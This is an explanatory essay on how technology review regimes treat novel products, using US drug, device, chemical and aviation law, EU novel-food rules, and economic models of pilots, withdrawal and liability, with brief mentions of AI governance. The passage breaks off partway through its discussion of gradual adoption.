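# Novelty as an exemption from scrutiny in technology oversight

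## How review regimes work and where novelty enters

A review regime is the set of rules and bodies that determine whether a firm may sell or use a product, and on what evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs one for medicines and medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration runs one for aircraft, and the European Union has one for foods that Europeans did not eat to any significant degree before 1997. Review is easiest when a product resembles earlier ones, because reviewers then have data on similar products and tests and rules that fit the new one. For the purposes of oversight, a product is novel if reviewers lack one or more of these, so a recent product is not necessarily novel.

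Regulators sometimes review a novel product more lightly than a familiar one, so its novelty works as an exemption from scrutiny. They may approve it on thinner evidence, exempt it for a while, or never review it because no rule gives them the power to. But many regimes review a product more heavily because it is novel. Which happens depends a good deal on how the regime works.

### The parts of a review regime

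The scope of a review regime determines which products are reviewed. Under US law since 1962, a drug is "new" if experts do not generally recognise it as safe and effective for the use on its label. It is also new if studies have persuaded the experts but people have not yet used it to a material extent or for a material time outside those studies. In 1973, the US Supreme Court considered how far this law reached in a case about capsules, syrups and tablets containing an extract of citrus peel. The manufacturer had cleared most of them with the FDA in the 1950s. It argued that they had since stopped being new drugs, which would have exempted them from the 1962 requirement to prove that a drug works. An expert panel had found no proof that the products were effective for any medical use, and the Court held the manufacturer to the requirement.

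Under the federal rule in force in 2026, a drug within the scope must undergo safety tests by all methods reasonably applicable, and well-controlled studies must show that it does what its maker claims. The rule is *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application) in the eCFR, the online code of US regulations.

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence, and to lose if it is missing. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983), an essay critical of American safety law, distinguishes two ways of assigning this burden. Under "screening", a firm needs permission before it starts, so it must apply, pay for the tests and show that the product is acceptable. Under "standard setting", the firm carries on with its business until an agency writes a rule, and the agency must find the evidence to justify that rule. The FDA screens new drugs, while the Occupational Safety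 and Health Administration sets standards for workplaces. Huber noted that the two agencies use these different tools to regulate chemically similar toxins.

A review regime also needs a default for products that the reviewer has too little evidence to judge. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models. The 1962 amendments required the FDA's approval instead. Today, under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect, and the eCFR rule lists insufficient information about safety as a reason to refuse one. A drug with too little safety evidence could therefore have reached patients under the 1938 default but could be kept off the market today.

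A regime may also keep some power over a product after its release. The 1962 amendments require the FDA to withdraw an approval when new information shows that substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking. Under *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2015), which governs novel foods, the European Commission can require a firm to monitor how people use a food after its authorisation, and the firm must report any new information about the food's safety.

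### Review before and after release

Regimes differ in how much of the work they do before a product goes on sale. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare three tools. Liability makes a firm pay when its product does harm. Withdrawal regulation lets a judge or regulator order a product off the market. Authorisation requires approval before release and usually comes with a power to withdraw later. Their comparison of four fields shows how unevenly regulators use them:

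| Field | Approval before release | Withdrawal after release | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer products | Little | Little | Important |
| Aircraft | Certification, lenient | Some surveillance | Important |
| Medicines | Clinical trials | Some surveillance | Rare |
| Business practices | Limited, except for mergers | Limited | Antitrust litigation |

A drug takes twelve years on average to get from pre-clinical testing to FDA approval, and a medical device takes three to seven. The tests that led to the Boeing 737 MAX's authorisation took less than two years. Henry and colleagues suggest that aircraft oversight relies more on the threat of liability, so a short review in one field does not necessarily mean weak oversight overall.

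Their model also shows exactly how the two stages connect. Let *q* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a product is good for society. Before release, an ideal planner pays for tests as long as *q* lies between a lower cutoff *s\** and an upper cutoff *S\**. The planner abandons the product if *q* falls to *s\** and releases it if *q* rises to *S\**. After release, ordinary use continues to produce evidence, perhaps at a different speed, and the planner withdraws the product if *q* falls to a third cutoff, *z\**. The model assumes that testing before release produces information. Where no useful test exists, *q* does not change however long the planner waits, so the planner has to decide based on the initial guess.

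### The two errors

A reviewer can let a harmful product through or block a good one. The classic American example of the first error dates from 1937, before the FDA had power to approve drugs in advance. *Certified Safe* recounts how S.E. Massengill brought out a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested the liquid for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

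Blocking a good product leaves fewer traces. Huber complained that American patients often waited years for valuable drugs that other countries had already licensed. He also described how a good product can be lost without being refused. If tests for a licence cost $20 million and a pesticide would earn its maker $19 million, the maker never applies, even if the pesticide is completely safe.

*The Australian experiment*, a study of how Australia decided which surgical and diagnostic procedures to pay for, compares wrong approvals with wrong refusals in a table. When a procedure is wrongly approved, the victims are identifiable and the error corrects itself, but neither is true when a procedure is wrongly refused. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to errors from approving compared with errors from holding back, and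 that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

A wrong approval is easier to correct when the harm appears quickly and the product can be recalled. The 1937 error came to light because patients died within weeks and doctors reported the deaths, and FDA inspectors could then collect the 234 gallons that remained. A harm that takes thirty years to appear gives no such early signal, and some products are impossible to recall. Koh (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, builds a model of technology regulation around this problem. Society can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can reverse, or by waiting, which delays the gains. Governments face the same choice over AI. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* describes it as an "evidence dilemma", in which slow action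 may expose citizens to harm and action without technical understanding may produce badly designed rules.

### Recent products, missing rules and unmeasured risks

People use the word "new" for a recent product, for a product that no rule fits, and for a risk that nobody can yet measure. These are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but any one can occur without the others.

Imagine a headband that went on sale last week and plays low tones at night to help people sleep. Although it is recent, reviewers have everything they need to assess it. The safety rules for household electronics cover it, and engineers know how to measure how loud and how hot it gets.

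Now suppose the maker adds a sensor that wakes the wearer when breathing stops. Sleep clinics have used such sensors for decades and can measure how often the sensors miss a pause in breathing. But no rule covers that risk, because the electronics rules deal only with shock, heat and noise, and the medical device rules apply only to products sold for diagnosis. The maker has carefully avoided selling this one for that purpose.

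Fifteen years later, the legislature has closed that gap and the headband is an ordinary purchase. A researcher asks whether people who wore it every night as infants will lose their hearing in middle age. Although the product is old and the rules are clear, no one can measure this risk yet, because nobody who wore the headband as an infant is older than fifteen.

A technology can be new without requiring new law. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of the electric can opener, which extended what people could do but required no legal change. Where law and technology do fail to match, she identifies four kinds of problem: a new activity may need its own law, it may be unclear how existing law applies, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or the reason for a rule may have disappeared. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an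 Age of Technological Change*, distinguishes a gap, where the law is silent, from an obsolete rule, which is still in force but no longer does much good. In oversight, an obsolete rule can be harder to spot than a gap because a review still visibly takes place.

Unmeasured risk is more a scientific problem than a legal one. A rule covered engineered nanomaterials in food, but the European Union regulation acknowledges that there was little toxicological information on them and that existing toxicity tests might need changes. For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that certain problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real use, so tests before release are inadequate. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) says that little is typically known about emerging technologies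 at first and that they keep changing, so early measurements may soon be out of date.

Legislators often avoid these distinctions by picking a date. In the EU, a food can count as novel if people there did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997. A food that has been part of the customary diet in another country for centuries can be legally novel in Europe, although the regulation offers a faster procedure for foods eaten safely elsewhere for at least 25 years. In the US, according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Process (Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation)* (2017), a medical device falls automatically into class III, the strictest class, whatever its risk, if its type was not on the market before the 1976 device law and the agency has not classified that type since. Its maker can then ask for a lower class, and the FDA must decide within 120 days. The FDA used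 this process to move a suction device for treating wounds down to class II.

### What regulators can do with a product they cannot evaluate

Regulators can hold a new product back. The device rule does so until someone makes the case for a lower class or for full approval. The EU regulation lets the authorities apply the precautionary principle when they cannot assess a food's safety and scientific uncertainty persists, which in practice means leaving the food off the permitted list. It also makes applicants explain why their test methods suit nanomaterials, so applicants must deal with the lack of an established test. Huber saw this as the general pattern in American law. Congress set standards for cars but had aircraft screened, and it treated new chemicals, pesticides and sources of pollution more strictly than old ones. His examples describe the law of 1983, and he collected them to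 attack it, but the device and food rules show that the pattern has lasted.

Another response is to approve the product on less evidence than usual. The approval is provisional if the firm must supply the rest of the evidence later. The best-known example is the accelerated approval of drugs in the United States.

Regulators can also exempt a product temporarily. A grace period delays when a rule takes effect. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised pilot in which the regulator relaxes some rules for the firms it admits. Some products, however, get a temporary exemption because they are already on the market, rather than because they are new. In 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs work, it gave makers of drugs already cleared for sale at least two years to find the evidence. When the EU's novel food law first covered some foods that were already lawfully on sale, the EU let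 them stay on the market until their review was over.

Finally, a product may escape review because no rule covers it. This can be an accident of drafting or a deliberate choice to wait. Ahern's *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation* (2025) reports that before 2017, governments around the world thought the financial uses of distributed ledgers, the shared transaction records behind cryptocurrencies, were too immature to consider regulating. Ahern counts passive "wait and see" as a form of under-regulation. Advanced AI has been in a similar position. In 2024, *Certified Safe* reported that any tests American developers ran before release were voluntary. CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that by early 2026 many companies had published frontier safety frameworks, their own policies for assessing and limiting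 severe risks, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to write risk management into law.

Holding a product back does not benefit its maker. Approval on less evidence, temporary exemption and the absence of any rule all lighten oversight, but novelty may not be the reason. For example, the eCFR rule on drugs requires the FDA to apply several of its grounds for refusal differently, including insufficient information, when a drug is for a life-threatening or severely debilitating illness. An equally novel drug for hay fever does not qualify. The different treatment is based on patients' need, and it often applies to novel drugs because patients with no good treatment are often waiting for a new one.

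Small scale can also be the real reason for an exemption that appears to rest on novelty. Ahern defends small regulatory experiments, arguing that they give rapid feedback and limit the harm from failure. That argument applies equally to a familiar product in a small trial, and it no longer holds once a novel product reaches millions of people. Whether an exemption rests on novelty depends on whether a familiar product that met the same need, or had equally few users, would also have received it.

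## When missing evidence counts against a new product, and when it counts in its favour

American law used to allow new industrial chemicals by default and now holds them back by default. For the first forty years of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a firm could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did nothing. Since 2016, the firm has had to wait until the agency makes a finding about the chemical's risk.

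### New chemicals under the 1976 Act

*Public Law 94-469* (1976), as the U.S. Congress passed it, required a firm to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it began to make a new chemical. The notice had to include any test data the firm already had and describe any other data on health or environmental effects that it knew of or could reasonably find. The firm did not have to run any tests. The EPA could extend the period by up to 90 days for good cause. If the agency took no action in that time, the firm could go ahead.

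The EPA could restrict a chemical because it knew too little about it, but only if it also found that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that firms would make a substantial quantity and a lot of it could reach people or the environment. It needed much the same findings to make a firm run tests. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, calls this a "Catch 22", because the agency often needed tests to get the evidence of risk that would let it require them. Manufacturers used this argument to challenge test requirements.

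Few firms tested voluntarily. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. Some tests took more than a year or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The EPA therefore relied largely on models that predict a chemical's toxicity from tested chemicals with a similar molecular structure. In a 2001 study of polymers by the manufacturer PPG Industries, the models were highly accurate in predicting toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time in predicting effects on algae growth. The EPA believed, based on limited validation studies, that its models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard.

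The models work only if somebody has already tested a similar chemical. Wagner describes how the EPA kept a list of 45 suspect chemical families and often required extensive tests of new members. Resemblance to a known hazard gave the agency the sign of risk it needed. If a chemical resembled nothing on file, the EPA had little basis for holding it back unless the firm planned to make a lot of it, so a lack of data could work as an exemption.

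By 2005, the EPA's reviews had led to action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. Firms withdrew over 1,600 notices, sometimes after learning that the EPA planned controls. The agency issued orders on over 1,200 chemicals that required workplace controls, or toxicity tests once production reached a certain volume. But about 80% of notices never went beyond the initial screening. After production began, a firm could also make far more of the chemical than its notice had estimated, or sell it for other uses, unless the EPA had written a rule for that chemical.

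### What changed in 2016

The 2016 amendment changed an "and" to an "or", so under the U.S. Code insufficient information is now enough by itself to oblige the EPA to issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical to the extent necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present such a risk, the firm may start at once. If the EPA misses its deadline, the firm generally gets its fee back but still has no permission to start. Under the Code's section on testing, the agency can also order tests simply because it needs the results to review a notice.

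The EPA (2016) wrote that the amendment had "changed the fundamental nature" of its review, and it applied the new standard immediately to about 115 notices that it was already considering. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency had previously made a risk determination for about 20% of submissions and dropped the other 80%, which let those chemicals go to market. It now has to make a determination for every notice. The results for completed notices, with two contrasting fiscal years, were:

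| Outcome | June 2016 to 1 April 2025 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 267 | 20 |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 79 | 86 |
| Barred, permanently or until tests are done | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 466 | 54 | 39 |
| Total | 2,267 | 402 | 145 |

The EPA issued only 23 orders barring chemicals, and a federal appeals court struck down nine of them in March 2024. Of the chemicals that received a determination, 56% could go to market only with restrictions. Some of those restrictions followed a finding of possible risk rather than a gap in the data, so the figure does not measure how often missing data alone led to restrictions. Still, under the new default, the EPA has usually allowed sale with conditions rather than refusing it.

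Outcomes also varied widely under the same statute. The EPA allowed 66% of completed notices without restrictions in 2019 and 14% in 2023. Firms may have submitted different kinds of chemicals in those years, but such a large change suggests that outcomes depend heavily on how the agency interprets words like "insufficient" and "not likely".

The amendment did not require firms to test their chemicals before they apply. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Releases First Determinations for New Chemicals under New TSCA* (2016) reports that the first four determinations all relied on structural models and data on similar chemicals. All four chemicals passed. Wagner complained in a co-written Undark essay (2020) that manufacturers still had no legal obligation to assess the toxicity of their own chemicals. Congress made firms bear much of the risk of losing for lack of evidence, but left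 much of the duty to produce that evidence with the EPA.

Firms now bear more of the burden of delay. On 1 April 2025, 427 notices were under review. Only 84 had arrived in the previous six months, so about 340 had been waiting longer than that, although the law limits reviews to 90 days, or 180 with extensions. Firms were responsible for some of the delay, since 136 of the notices were waiting for the submitter to act.

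Firms also submit fewer new chemicals than they used to. They filed 589 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2015, according to the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, and 167 in fiscal 2024. It is hard to know whether the chemicals they didn't submit would have been useful, harmful or both. The burden of proof is one possible cause of the decline, and higher fees are another. IUPUI's *Is the TSCA Impeding Innovation in New Chemicals?* notes that in October 2018 the EPA raised its fee for the largest companies from $2,500 to $16,000. Notices fell from 371 to 178 in the fiscal year that began that month.

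The amended law is still in dispute. In August 2026, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken it (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). That month, two campaign groups announced a lawsuit over chemicals the agency had approved for making semiconductors (Bergeson, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*, 2026).

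### Devices without a predecessor

Medical device law makes novelty a reason for heavier review. A maker can use a lighter procedure, the 510(k) notification, to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, which the FDA calls a predicate. A new type of device has no predicate, so it starts in class III, which requires full premarket approval.

Reviewers compare a new device with an older one rather than with a fixed standard of safety. This gives makers a reason to present a product as more familiar than it is. It also means a harmless invention can face a heavier review than a riskier product with a predecessor.

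Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 for harmless inventions. The process was slow at first. According to the FDA's *Device Classification Under Section 513(f)(2)(De Novo)*, a maker had to submit a 510(k) notification, wait for the FDA to find that the device was not substantially equivalent to anything, and then request a lower class within 30 days. Makers have been able to apply directly since July 2012, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*.

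According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the maker must show that general controls, alone or with special controls written for that type of device, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. If the maker succeeds, the FDA puts the device in class I or II, and it can serve as a predicate for others. FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) notes that later makers of the same type of device can then use the 510(k) procedure where it applies. The first maker therefore pays for evidence that gets its competitors a lighter review. The route is closed to device types that the FDA has already judged to belong in class III.

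### Aircraft features without a standard

When an aircraft has a design feature that no safety standard covers, *14 C.F.R. § 21.16* directs the Federal Aviation Administration to write "special conditions", which *14 C.F.R. § 11.19* describes as regulations for one particular design. They must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules.

Cranfield Aerospace modified the Cessna 525, a small jet, by adding winglets and an active system that reduces the load on the wings. The FAA found that its rules had no adequate standard for this combination and proposed special conditions for it. Novelty added a step to the review but did not raise the level of safety the aircraft had to reach.

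This approach works if engineers understand the new feature well enough to say what equivalent safety requires. They know how to measure the load on a wing, for example. Writing a special condition would be much harder if nobody had worked out how the product could fail.

### Marchant's case against harsher rules for new technologies

Marchant (2008), in *Lessons for New Technologies*, argues that regulators are systematically biased against new technologies, and that the problem has worsened since Huber described it in 1983. His clearest example is crops that resist herbicides. Developers can produce them by genetic engineering or by using chemicals or radiation to cause mutations. Marchant sees no reason to think the engineered crops are riskier, since engineering changes genes more precisely. Yet the US and the European Union regulated the engineered crops strictly and largely ignored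 those made with chemicals or radiation.

Marchant blames public fear of unfamiliar technologies, sensational news coverage and activist campaigns. He recounts how dozens of people in Germany reported breathing injuries after using a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano. The news made front pages around the world, and some organisations called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology products. Interest vanished a few days later, when the German government announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology, even though the reported injuries had not changed.

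His main legal remedy is a principle of non-discrimination. Regulators would judge each product by evidence of its own risk, and could treat it differently because of how a firm made it only if they had clear evidence that the method affected that risk. He would also reject the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean that a technology's proponents must show that it is safe before selling it.

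The crop example is persuasive, but it isn't really about missing evidence. Regulators were penalising genetic engineering because it was unfamiliar, although the National Research Council had studied the crops and concluded that the process created "no new categories of risk". Marchant's argument is weaker for nanomaterials, which are closer to being truly novel. He cites a review that found no conclusive data showing that toxic effects would become a major problem. If few people have done the relevant tests, the materials could still be safe or dangerous, and a rule that waits for clear evidence of danger gives the product the benefit of the doubt.

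### Wagner's case against rules that wait for proof of harm

Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that such rules give firms a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose a firm expects to earn $5 million from a new chemical. Tests would cost $300,000 and have a one in ten chance of revealing a hazard, which would lead to restrictions costing the firm $2 million. If the firm can sell without testing, the tests have an expected cost of $500,000 and bring in nothing, since a good result only lets the firm sell a product it could already sell. If the firm can sell only after a good result, testing has an expected profit of $4.2 million, while not testing earns nothing.

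The law made testing even less attractive by requiring firms to report adverse findings to the EPA. Wagner concludes that "ignorance is bliss" and adds that agencies tend to regulate the best-studied hazards first, so firms may shift to substances that are less studied but no safer.

The same agency's treatment of pesticides supports her argument. EPA regulations list more than a hundred studies that help determine a pesticide's effects, and the maker of a new pesticide must complete a series of required tests before selling it. By contrast, Wagner reports that 80% of the roughly 45,000 industrial chemicals in commerce before 1984 had no toxicity information. The EPA spent more than thirteen years on a rule requiring tests for neurological effects, and the final rule covered ten chemicals and only some of the effects.

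Many firms may have avoided testing because it was too expensive, so these figures do not prove that they feared the results. EPA officials told GAO that when the EPA asked for test data, companies often dropped chemicals with uncertain prospects because they might not recover the cost. Under a voluntary programme that began in 1998, firms also agreed to provide basic data on most of the roughly 2,800 chemicals made in the largest quantities, although they declined for about 300. Wagner argues that they cooperated because the EPA had more power to require tests of high-volume chemicals anyway.

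Fear of lawsuits may not make firms test. In a later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) argues that ignorance protects firms in court too, because injured people need the same scientific information to show what caused their injuries. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs draws the opposite conclusion from Marchant's. He defends putting the burden of proof on firms because it makes them research risks before any harm occurs, and he denies that this requires eliminating all risk.

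### Which features of a regime decide between them

Marchant and Wagner can both be right about the same law. When the EPA began reviewing new chemicals in 1979, about 62,000 others were already in commerce. By 2005, it had required tests for fewer than 200 of them. New chemicals had to go through a 90-day review, so the Act favoured old products over new ones, as Marchant and Huber would expect, but it also favoured untested products over tested ones, which is Wagner's concern. Wagner compares this imbalance to the one Huber criticised.

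Her argument applies most strongly where a product can go on sale without evidence and the regulator needs signs of harm before it can demand any. Changing only one of these conditions may not help much. A regulator that can order tests freely can still run out of time if the product goes on sale automatically after 90 days. Similar questions arise in AI. Under its frontier safety framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it is measurable, and there is a dispute over how much evidence governments need before they regulate.

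Marchant's argument is strongest when a product cannot leave the stricter category even with good evidence. Engineered crops could not leave it in 2008, but low-risk devices have been able to since Congress created the De Novo route. Leaving the category must also be affordable, or firms will abandon harmless products that would earn less than the tests cost, like the pesticide in Huber's example.

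American chemicals law reduces this problem with exemptions for small quantities. A firm that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year can apply for a shorter review. The EPA must still find that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk, and it may limit how the firm processes, uses or disposes of it. Requests for these and other exemptions make up more than half of the new-chemical applications the agency receives each year. Between June 2016 and April 2025, the EPA granted 1,966 of the 2,499 exemption requests it finished reviewing. A low-volume exemption covers only the firm that applied, so any other firm that wants to make the chemical must submit its own notice.

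## When releasing a product early is a good way to learn about it

A low-volume exemption limits how many people a new chemical can harm, but it doesn't require anyone to learn from their exposure. The best case for lighter early review depends on that learning. Some facts about a product appear only when people use it, so a regulator that waits for those facts before allowing any use may wait forever.

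Delaying a product's release can also hurt people or deprive them of something useful. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) gives examples of precautionary US bans with different results. The ban on thalidomide averted severe harm, while the ban on cyclamate, a sweetener, removed a product that showed little evidence of harm in countries that kept it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

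David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," as he put it in a sentence reprinted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time people know what to change, change is slow and expensive.

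His example was the car. In 1908, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or smog. Gans (2024) adds the nuclear reactor in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs than light-water ones and were probably safer. But the US Navy's submarines used light-water reactors, so private companies developed those for power stations, and the alternatives fell behind.

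Control over a technology weakens partly because people come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct later controls.

Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, with mistakes that are quick and cheap to discover and cheap to undo. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this advice depends on the predictions Collingridge had given up on. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. In 1908, nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, or what the pollution would cost if nobody monitored it. Croy answers that most technologies fall between total ignorance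 and knowledge that comes too late. For example, forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could have said about the petrol car.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a regulator is in that middle position. A new product has a 70% chance of being beneficial, in which case each user gains 1 unit of value a month, and a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case each user loses 4. The average result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 per user-month. If the regulator has to make a final decision today, it should refuse.

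Now suppose the regulator can run a pilot with 1,000 users for six months, which will show whether the product is beneficial or harmful. The pilot's expected net harm is 6,000 user-months × 0.5 = 3,000. If the product is beneficial, 100,000 people then use it for 60 months and gain 6 million. If it is harmful, the regulator withdraws it. The product has a 70% chance of being beneficial, so the expected gain from wide release after the pilot is 4.2 million.

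The pilot is worth so much because it lets the regulator decide after seeing the result. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". Here it is 4,197,000, the pilot's expected value minus the zero the regulator would get by refusing today.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Refuse the product | 0 |
| Pilot with 1,000 users, then decide | 4,197,000 |
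| Release to 100,000 users, then decide after six months | 3,900,000 |
| The same wide release, but withdrawal takes 24 more months | 1,020,000 |
| Release to 100,000 users for 60 months and learn nothing | −3,000,000 |

Without a cap on users, the same six months of learning would bring an expected loss of 300,000 rather than 3,000, which is still small compared with 4.2 million. The cap matters more when the possible harm is greater. If a harmful product did 40 units of harm to each user per month instead of 4, six months of uncapped use would bring an expected loss of 6.78 million, and refusing would be better. The capped pilot would bring an expected loss of about 68,000 and would still be well worth running.

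A slow withdrawal does more damage in this example than the missing cap. If withdrawing a harmful product from 100,000 people takes another 24 months, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100,000 × 24 × 4 = 2.88 million. With only 1,000 users, the expected loss from the same delay is 28,800, so a cap also limits the damage from a slow withdrawal.

The most important condition is that the trial produces real evidence. If nobody ever learns which kind of product it is, wide release loses 3 million, and a pilot loses a smaller amount for the same reason.

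The example also shows the cost of delay. Suppose a laboratory study could settle the question without exposing anyone, but would take two years, and the product will be obsolete in 66 months. A good product would then have 42 months on the market instead of 60. The expected loss is 1.26 million, over 400 times the cost of the pilot.

### How much a small pilot can reveal

Real pilots are rarely conclusive. Suppose a pilot never raises a false alarm but misses some harmful products, and the regulator allows wide release whenever the pilot finds no harm. Release is worthwhile only if the product then has at least an 80% chance of being good, because at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). If that chance was 70% before the pilot, the pilot must catch at least 42% of harmful products to raise it to 80%.

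Whether releasing a product to 1,000 users will reveal a harm depends on how common the harm is. If it affects one user in ten, about 100 of them will experience it. If it affects one in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will. Even when users are harmed, it may go unnoticed unless someone has a duty to look. Drug regulators try to deal with this by requiring confirmatory trials after an early approval.

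Gans models learning in a way that is much less favourable to small pilots. He assumes that harm can come to light only through use, and that the chance of spotting it equals the share of the economy using the technology. If *h* is the initial probability of harm and *I* is that share, then after a period with no bad news the probability falls to

*h*(1 − *I*) / [*h*(1 − *I*) + (1 − *h*)]

By this formula, a pilot with 1,000 of the example's 100,000 users and no bad news lowers the probability of harm from 30% to only 29.8%. The pilot would need about 42,000 users before an absence of bad news could justify wide release. A tight cap on users can therefore limit how much a regulator learns. Close monitoring helps because it provides more evidence from each user.

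### When to approve, withdraw or sue

Henry and colleagues work out how bad the evidence must become before a regulator should withdraw a product. In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, and evidence arrives as a steady but noisy stream that everyone can see. After release, this evidence costs nothing to collect apart from any harm the product does. Withdrawal is immediate, free and permanent. An ideal planner withdraws the product once the odds that it is good fall to

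(harm if bad ÷ benefit if good) × *k*, where *k* = [√(1 + 4*r*/*m*) − 1] / [√(1 + 4*r*/*m*) + 1]

Here *r* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future and *m* measures how fast use produces information. If use produces no information, *k* is 1, and the planner in the example requires odds of 4 to 1 that the product is good, or 80%. If *m* is half of *r*, *k* falls to one half and the planner requires only 2 to 1, or 67%. A product with a 70% chance of being good should then stay on the market, although its users lose on average, because the information is worth more than the losses. A planner who hasn't released it yet might still prefer to test it first, if tests are cheap.

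Unlike this planner, an unregulated firm in the model would release its product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad. Liability can correct this by charging the firm for each month that a bad product is on sale. If the firm captures the whole benefit of a good product, full liability for the harm of a bad one leads it to make the ideal decisions. If other people also benefit, as they do when a vaccine slows an epidemic, full liability makes the firm give up on testing and withdraw the product too early, so the best charge is lower than the full harm.

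Under authorisation, the regulator sets the standards for approval and withdrawal, but the firm still decides how long to keep paying for tests. When the benefits to others are small, the regulator should keep both standards at their ideal levels and add some liability. When they are large, it should drop liability and set both standards below the ideal, so the firm has enough reason to keep testing. Henry and colleagues think this reasoning justified earlier approval of COVID-19 vaccines and protection from lawsuits.

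That result allows leniency because of the benefits to others, so an equally uncertain familiar product would also qualify. The result also depends on good evidence and quick withdrawal after release, and Henry and colleagues report problems with both. Poor reporting hampers the surveillance of drugs on the market, and the Federal Aviation Administration rarely uses its power to ground aircraft.

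Relying on evidence gathered after release may also lead firms to gather less beforehand. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm can spend resources investigating harm before release, but this lowers its chance of developing a successful product. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on sale. They find that rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently at that stage give the firm no reason to investigate earlier. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, discovering harm only gets the firm fined. If the regulator would ban such products, evidence could prevent the ban, but fines under the efficient rules would take all the firm's profit.

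Wagner argues that firms benefit from ignorance. To get firms to investigate early, Figueroa and colleagues suggest making the regulator's later decisions less efficient, for example by letting it ban a product without proof even when the expected harm is small. Their results apply to products that firms cannot easily modify after discovering a harm, such as asbestos. A firm that could fix the problem cheaply might have more reason to look for it.

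### Why gradual adoption can be best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make almost the opposite assumption about learning from Gans. They consider a technology, such as generative AI, that can spread through every sector of the economy and may or may not lead to a disaster. Society learns about this simply as time passes, however many sectors use the technology. If *μ* is the probability that a disaster will ever come and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then each year without one lowers the probability according to

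d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

With their numbers, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year, so twenty years without a disaster would lower *μ* to about 8%.

After a disaster, each sector using the new technology has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back. A planner should let a sector adopt the technology only if

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output today, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies and *α* is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. It includes the output the old technology would have produced, plus the damage from the new one, *δ*, minus what the new one still produces. The two technologies improve at rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ, and *ρ* is the discount rate.

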